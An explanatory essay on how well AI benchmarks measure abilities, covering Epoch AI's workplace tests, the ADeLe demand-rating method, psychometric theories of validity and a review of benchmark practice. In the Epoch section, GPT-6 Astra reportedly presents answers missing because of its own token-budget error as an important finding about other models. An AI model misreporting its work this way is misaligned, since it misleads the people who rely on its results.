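Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. One of its researchers tried to automate his job with them in February 2026, but they failed every task. In a larger test in October, the organization gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

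Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best on Epoch AI's tasks, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Both were also near the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering, but their average results on Epoch AI's tasks were the same.

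In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. None of the six models in the test met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

According to the October report, a score of 65% is a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted a report like that would be badly misled, even if much of the rest were correct.

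Hong and colleagues warn that a model that scores 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, since it may have met the easier requirements. Also, if a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks makes the result somewhat understate what AI can do. The organization removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing the tasks that models can do leaves only tasks that they fail. The result is better read as a list of jobs at Epoch AI that still need a person than as an estimate of how much of its work AI can do.

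It's less clear why the models fell short. They did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on those that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Most benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks, which suggests that they measure one part of the work accurately and leave out the rest. A simple check might be to show Astra the records of the failed runs from the pilot experiment and ask what went wrong. A correct answer would mean that it could diagnose the problem but hadn't thought to look, and a wrong one that it lacked a basic skill in running experiments, whatever its benchmark scores.

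This evidence also comes from one small research organization, which judged tasks it chose itself. Eleven tasks are too few to rank models that perform similarly, and a law firm or a warehouse could get very different results.

### Predicting success from an item's demands

The strongest evidence that test results can predict success on unfamiliar tasks comes from a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which rates what each item requires, estimates how much of each requirement a model can handle, and compares the two instead of using the overall score.

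The ratings use 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. Each level is meant to be about ten times as selective as the one below, so roughly one person in 100 should be able to solve an item at level 3 and one in 1,000 an item at level 4, but nobody has yet calibrated these proportions on people. A nineteenth rating records the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

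In one psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for it, a test-taker has to keep track of what Sally believes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, with three people rating each item, and discussed their larger disagreements to settle them. GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Rating 50 items on one scale took a person 30 to 60 minutes. At that speed, people would have needed about 3,000 to 6,000 hours to produce all of the nearly 290,000 ratings.

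The researchers then ran 15 models on the items and fitted an *ability profile* for each. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, they took the items at level 3 for natural science whose other demands were no higher than 3, and calculated the share the model got right. They did the same at the other levels and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve falls to 50%. An ability of 4 means the model gets about half of the level-4 items right, and more of the easier ones.

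This resembles item response theory, but an item's difficulty comes from a written scale instead of other models' results. The ADeLe Team consider this a major advantage over measures like Epoch AI's index, which they say shift as new models and benchmarks arrive. A profile is also less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural science items right and had an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator repeated each of the hardest items 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3.

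Ability estimates above 5 are less certain. The items only go up to level 5, so the researchers assume that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and give that assumption half the weight in fitting the curve. The estimates for the strongest models depend partly on this assumption.

A model's ability profile can explain scores that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the harder version of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while problems in the harder OlymMATH require around 4 and sometimes 5. Both scores are therefore consistent with a model that can reason up to about the level measured.

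### How well it works on new tasks

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program that uses an item's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of success on that item. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question. One made its prediction from an average of numerical codes for the question's words, and the other was a language model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained to predict success.

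They measured the program's accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. This is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A benchmark's average score gets exactly 0.5 because it gives every item the same chance.

| What was new to the program | Demand ratings | Word codes | Trained language model |
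|---|---|---|---|
| Only the items | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained language model, though they took far less computation to use. They did better on new material, and on new benchmarks their estimated chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the word codes and 12 for the language model. The text-based programs had probably learned which wording went with success on particular benchmarks, which helped little on others.

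A preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gives the results for each model, and they are less encouraging for reasoning models, the kind that now leads the field. For GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning, the demand ratings reached 0.826 on new benchmarks and the trained language model 0.740. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model and the strongest of the 15, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.704. The ratings did give much more accurate percentages for o1, with an average error of about 2 points instead of 10. The researchers attribute the weaker results for o1 to a shortage of very hard items, since a program can't learn which items defeat a model that seldom fails. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested with harder items. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since they developed this version.

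The preprint also reports that six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. So the good predictions don't show that models have 18 separate abilities, and they are compatible with a fairly strong general factor.

A larger limitation for predicting real work is that the new tasks were still benchmark items. The researchers left out tasks with long answers or several valid answers, because a program couldn't mark them reliably. That excludes most of the work that the maintainers, the trial participants and Epoch AI's staff judged. ADeLe is good evidence that results on some tests can predict results on quite different ones, but it hasn't been shown to predict whether a maintainer will accept a patch.

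The ratings could still help explain why a model fails at a job. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but according to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, its items differ mainly in how much the model has to search through the patient's details. A hospital could conclude from a low score that a model can't calculate, when it actually struggles to find the right numbers. An evaluator could also rate the demands of the job itself. If some of them exceed the model's abilities, failure is to be expected. If the model fails even though all of them are well within its abilities, either the profile is wrong or the job requires something that none of the scales covers, such as writing code that other people can maintain.

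## What would justify saying that a score measures an ability?

Suppose a developer says its new model can reason because it scored 85% on a reasoning benchmark. Even if the items were sound, the margin of error were small, and the score predicted how well the model does some job, this would not establish that the score measures reasoning. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, and Shepard (2016) describes a century of disagreement about what makes a test valid. Three answers to that question have been especially influential.

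### A place in a network

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association needed a standard for tests of qualities like anxiety, which have no agreed outcome to check a score against. Its work led to the idea of construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with palm sweating in students who are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the test's makers say that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too.

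The makers should therefore look for results that anxiety would explain and ambition wouldn't. In the example, scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is (0.45), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. That makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of expected relations a *nomological network* (a network of laws). A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a test measures the construct to the extent that its scores fit the expected relations.

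On this view, "this model can reason" implies many predictions. For example, the model should do well at logic, planning and unfamiliar puzzles, and its success shouldn't depend mainly on how many facts it knows. A single score can't confirm all of these predictions. People also have to agree on the network. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggression and the other that it doesn't. Two people who disagree about whether a model can reason may likewise mean different things by "reason".

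### An argument for a particular use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treats validity as a property of the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, rather than of the test. He describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test can be too narrow, as a reasoning benchmark would be if it contained only mathematics, or the scores can be affected by something other than what the test is meant to measure. For example, difficult wording lowers a poor reader's score on a test of subject knowledge, and a familiar passage raises a student's score on a reading test. Many of the false fails and false passes in AI benchmarks are examples of this second problem.

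Whether it is a fault for something to influence a score depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Skill at explaining mathematical ideas should not affect the score on a test of mathematical knowledge, but Messick notes that American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader goal, "mathematical power," which includes that skill.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this view into a procedure. The evaluator first writes out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision, then looks for evidence on each inference, especially the most doubtful. For the developer's model, the reasoning might go like this:

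1. The model got 85% of these items right.
2. It would do about as well on other items of the same kind.
3. Items of this kind require reasoning.
4. A model that reasons well here will reason well about contracts.
5. A law firm can therefore let it review contracts.

Running the model on ten thousand more items of the same kind would strengthen only the inference to the second statement. Kane worried that without a plan like this, researchers would collect whatever evidence was easiest to get.

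The professional standards for testing in the United States follow this approach. According to Shepard, they define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Critics object that the idea has become too broad, particularly because Messick also includes the social consequences of testing. A test of hacking skill could measure that skill accurately and still do harm if criminals used it to choose a model. Messick's partial answer is that a test's makers must investigate harm caused by faulty measurement, while harm that follows from accurate measurement is a problem of social policy.

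### An ability that causes the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand.

A reasoning benchmark would measure reasoning if models had an ability to reason and the better reasoners scored higher because of that ability. If models scored higher because they had memorized more of the answers, the benchmark would not be measuring reasoning, even if its scores correlated well with those of other tests. Most people probably mean something close to this when they ask whether a benchmark "really" measures something.

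The standard is also hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has said clearly what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute instead of just behaving in ways we associate with reasoning in people. A strict follower of Borsboom and colleagues might conclude that benchmarks can't measure such abilities at all.

### Freiesleben's four steps

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) considers that conclusion too restrictive, because talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do. He recommends the network approach. Under Kane's procedure, researchers must provide evidence that a set of items requires reasoning, but they get little help in deciding what reasoning is. According to Freiesleben, even Kane (2013) accepts in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of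 Test Scores* that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

The first step is to specify the network, before writing any questions. Freiesleben borrows one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, completing a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and the top level is a general factor. The theory implies that people who reason well tend to have good working memories. Drawing on other research, he adds that reasoning should be roughly independent of emotional intelligence.

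Next, researchers build a separate test for each narrow task. An item on a number-sequence test might ask what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items should represent the full range of sequence problems, and the models shouldn't have trained on them. If two teams build sequence tests independently, scores on the two tests should agree closely. If someone plans to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should also predict how well models do that.

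The reasoning score is then a weighted average of the task scores, with weights from the theory. Researchers compute it for many models and check its correlations with other abilities. The score should correlate with working memory and have little relation to emotional intelligence.

The scores may not fit the network. Some studies suggest, for instance, that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory doesn't predict. In that case, either a test is faulty or the network is wrong for models, so the researchers revise one or the other and repeat the process.

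Critics have long said that psychologists' networks are too sparse to determine what their terms mean. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical problem, because people can take only a limited number of tests, while an evaluator can give a language model hundreds. That is an advantage, but there are far fewer models than people, and many models are closely related.

### Why one answer can't settle it

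The network approach rests on a view called *holism*, which Freiesleben traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine pictured our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. A word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its connections to other words in the web, such as "memory" and "inference," and no single observation defines it.

Holism also applies to testing. The claim that a model can reason doesn't by itself predict that it will answer 21 to the sequence question. The prediction needs several other assumptions:

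$$(R \land A \land F \land K) \rightarrow \text{the evaluator marks the answer correct}$$

Here *R* is the claim that the model can reason well enough for this item, *A* that it can add, *F* that it understands the expected format, and *K* that the answer key is right. If the evaluator marks the answer wrong, it follows only that at least one of these claims is false. A right answer is also ambiguous, because this is the Fibonacci sequence, one of the best known in mathematics, and a model could recite it without working anything out.

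More questions help if they rest on different assumptions. A model that continues 2, 5, 11, 23, 47 with 95 is less likely to be reciting than one that continues a much more famous sequence. But every sequence question depends on arithmetic and the same answer format, so even a thousand of them could mislead in the same direction. Cronbach and Meehl therefore give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behavior, since one mistaken assumption is unlikely to explain them all.

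Keystone questions avoid this problem only by relying on what examiners already know about how people make mistakes, and examiners lack much of that knowledge about language models.

Even under holism, some assumptions are less doubtful than others. If a program calculated the answer key and the model has added correctly in a hundred other problems, a wrong answer is fairly good evidence that the model failed to find the rule.

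### When the scores don't fit

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried something close to the third step on real data. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, labeled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, and dropped eight that gave unusable rankings. They then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

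In one analysis, researchers found little evidence that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities. They predicted models' answers on a pair of benchmarks, first using one estimated ability for both and then using a separate ability for each. If the two benchmarks measure different things, using separate abilities should predict the answers noticeably better. Doing so improved AUROC, the measure of accuracy used for ADeLe, by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks had no more in common than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

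Desai and colleagues compared three answer formats: multiple-choice questions, written answers that a program matches to a key, and written answers that another model grades. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. A developer could therefore improve its model's "reasoning" rank partly by making the model better at multiple choice.

It is much less clear what to change. The benchmarks may be bad tests of reasoning, or their makers may mean different but legitimate things by "reasoning". The problem may also be the sample, because the open models had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could hide a real difference between reasoning and knowledge. The human theory also predicts that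 the two correlate. A network that predicts only positive correlations is easy to confirm when nearly all capability benchmarks go up together, so a serious test needs to predict how strong each correlation should be, or which ones should be near zero.

Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this difficulty. They wrote that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. Freiesleben suggests suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design in AI is still immature. That is a sensible starting point, given how many faults auditors have found, but if researchers always blamed the benchmark, no evidence could count against the theory. As a safeguard, Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who revises the theory to fit the results to test the new version on fresh data.

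Freiesleben defends starting with a human theory partly because people will understand "reasoning" in its ordinary sense, and a network from human psychology keeps the technical meaning close to that. He accepts that the network for models may eventually look different. But each revision moves the technical meaning further from the ordinary one, which weakens this reason for starting with a human theory. If models turn out to be excellent at logic but have poor working memory, it might be better to report the two separately than to redefine "reasoning" to fit the scores.

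Proponents of the causal view object that even large correlations are not enough, because many unrelated skills, or differences in model size alone, could produce the pattern that a network predicts. Freiesleben answers that if an ability causes the scores, the scores should correlate, so checking for correlations is at least a necessary test. If no such cause exists, a good fit still gives some justification for describing models in psychological terms.

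A correlation between scores and performance may be enough to describe existing models, but it is a weak basis for predicting what happens when someone changes one. Suppose reasoning scores and success at legal work correlate at 0.8 across fifty models, and a developer then trains a new model intensively on reasoning puzzles. Its reasoning score will rise, but we can't tell from the correlation whether its legal work will improve.

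Cronbach and Meehl accepted experiments as well as correlations as evidence that a test measures an ability. They discuss coaching students for a test of intellectual ability. If the coaching also improves schoolwork, the rise in scores supports the test, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. An AI developer can run the same check by training a model on one benchmark and testing it on quite different work. When it includes such experiments, the network approach is much closer to the causal one than the usual contrast between them suggests.

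Psychology rarely meets these standards. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes abandoning nomological networks and judging psychological theories by how well they explain things.

### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model could help with the question that correlations leave open. Psychologists have occasionally had similar evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe Porteus's finding that brain surgery patients did worse on his maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the maze test was therefore a better measure of planning.

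Researchers can do this far more precisely with a language model, because they can switch off one component and rerun the same tests. Suppose that disabling a component lowered scores on syllogisms, sequences and planning problems but didn't affect vocabulary or factual recall, and that strengthening it raised the reasoning scores. This would be good evidence that the component contributes to all three kinds of reasoning. If each kind of problem depended on a different component, "reasoning" would look more like a label for several abilities, even if the scores correlated well.

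According to Freiesleben, researchers have so far identified mechanisms mostly for narrow matters, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. These mechanisms show that benchmark answers can have identifiable causes, but explaining how a model adds falls far short of explaining how it reasons.

Even convincing evidence of a mechanism in one model would leave part of the causal claim unproven. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that an explanation of differences between people doesn't automatically describe what happens within any one person. Conversely, a mechanism found in one model explains how that model solves problems, but not why another model scores ten points higher, unless the other model has a comparable mechanism that works better. To show that a benchmark measures reasoning in Borsboom's sense, researchers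 would have to examine the mechanisms in a range of models.

Simpler evidence of how a model reached its answers is already available. Messick thought that studying how people reach their answers was possibly the most illuminating evidence, and suggested asking them to think aloud. Cronbach and Meehl note that if students often fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score no longer means they are weak at mathematics. OpenAI read GPT-5.2's written reasoning on a task it had passed and found it recalling Django's release history, which the score didn't show.

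### What benchmark makers do

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks shows that ordinary practice is far from meeting any of these standards. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down with a language model and then human reviewers, and had 29 experts answer a set of questions about each remaining benchmark.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
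|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Many of the benchmarks' definitions are contested, although definitions look like their strongest area. The article puts the contested share at 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) imply slightly more than half. Only about a third of the benchmarks included a comparison with another test of the same thing, which is the simplest comparison the network approach requires.

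According to the article's appendix, only 23 of the reviewed benchmarks, or about 5%, compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. The article's figure of 31.2% for such comparisons consists mostly of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves.

In a finding more favorable to the benchmark makers, the reviewers judged that the claims matched the article's own definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in 18. Either most makers are careful or their definitions are loose enough to fit almost any claim. Some of the overreach probably comes later, when other people quote the scores.

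Small differences between these percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the thing being measured, say what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
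2. Test for skills that could interfere, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, and check their quality.
4. If the items come from an older dataset, report its faults and compare results on both versions.
5. Test for contamination and keep some items hidden.
6. Report uncertainty and use enough items to support the comparisons.
7. Study the models' mistakes to see whether they come from the ability in question or something else.
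8. Explain why the task and the scoring rule are good evidence of the ability.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Its creators described it as a way to probe informal reasoning and said its difficulty came from both reading and logic. The problems also require arithmetic, so a model could reason correctly but get the answer wrong because of a multiplication error. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 18 × 24, and having the scoring program calculate it. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that anyone who wants to treat it as a measure of logical reasoning needs to say more about how that performance relates to logical reasoning.

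### How much evidence a claim needs

That verdict is an example of a general rule in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured, the stronger the evidence must be. If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, we can reasonably expect it to solve linear algebra problems from a textbook too. Saying that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning is a much larger step.

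Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about something an evaluator could measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook problems, or about a construct, which can't be measured directly. They then ask whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about or something else. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, which people use to support claims ranging from narrow to broad.

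| Claim based on a GPQA score | Main evidence still needed |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The items cover those subjects well, and the result holds for other sets of questions |
| It can answer graduate-level questions in specialized sciences | GPQA scores predict success on such questions, including ones without printed options |
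| It has general reasoning abilities that go beyond current human specialties | A theory of reasoning, and results on many other tests that fit it |

A benchmark that doesn't support the broadest claim can still be good evidence for a narrower one. Salaudeen and colleagues think critics sometimes miss this and dismiss a benchmark entirely because it doesn't measure reasoning. Their framework also helps people who didn't build the benchmark decide what they can responsibly say about its scores.

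They add that nobody has yet written an explicit nomological network for AI abilities. Freiesleben's example covers only a few tasks and two expected relations. So the developer in the opening example can't yet show that an 85% score measures reasoning in general. If the developer had tested the model on problems that weren't in its training data, it could defend a more limited claim, such as that the model solves most new syllogisms and sequence problems of a stated difficulty.
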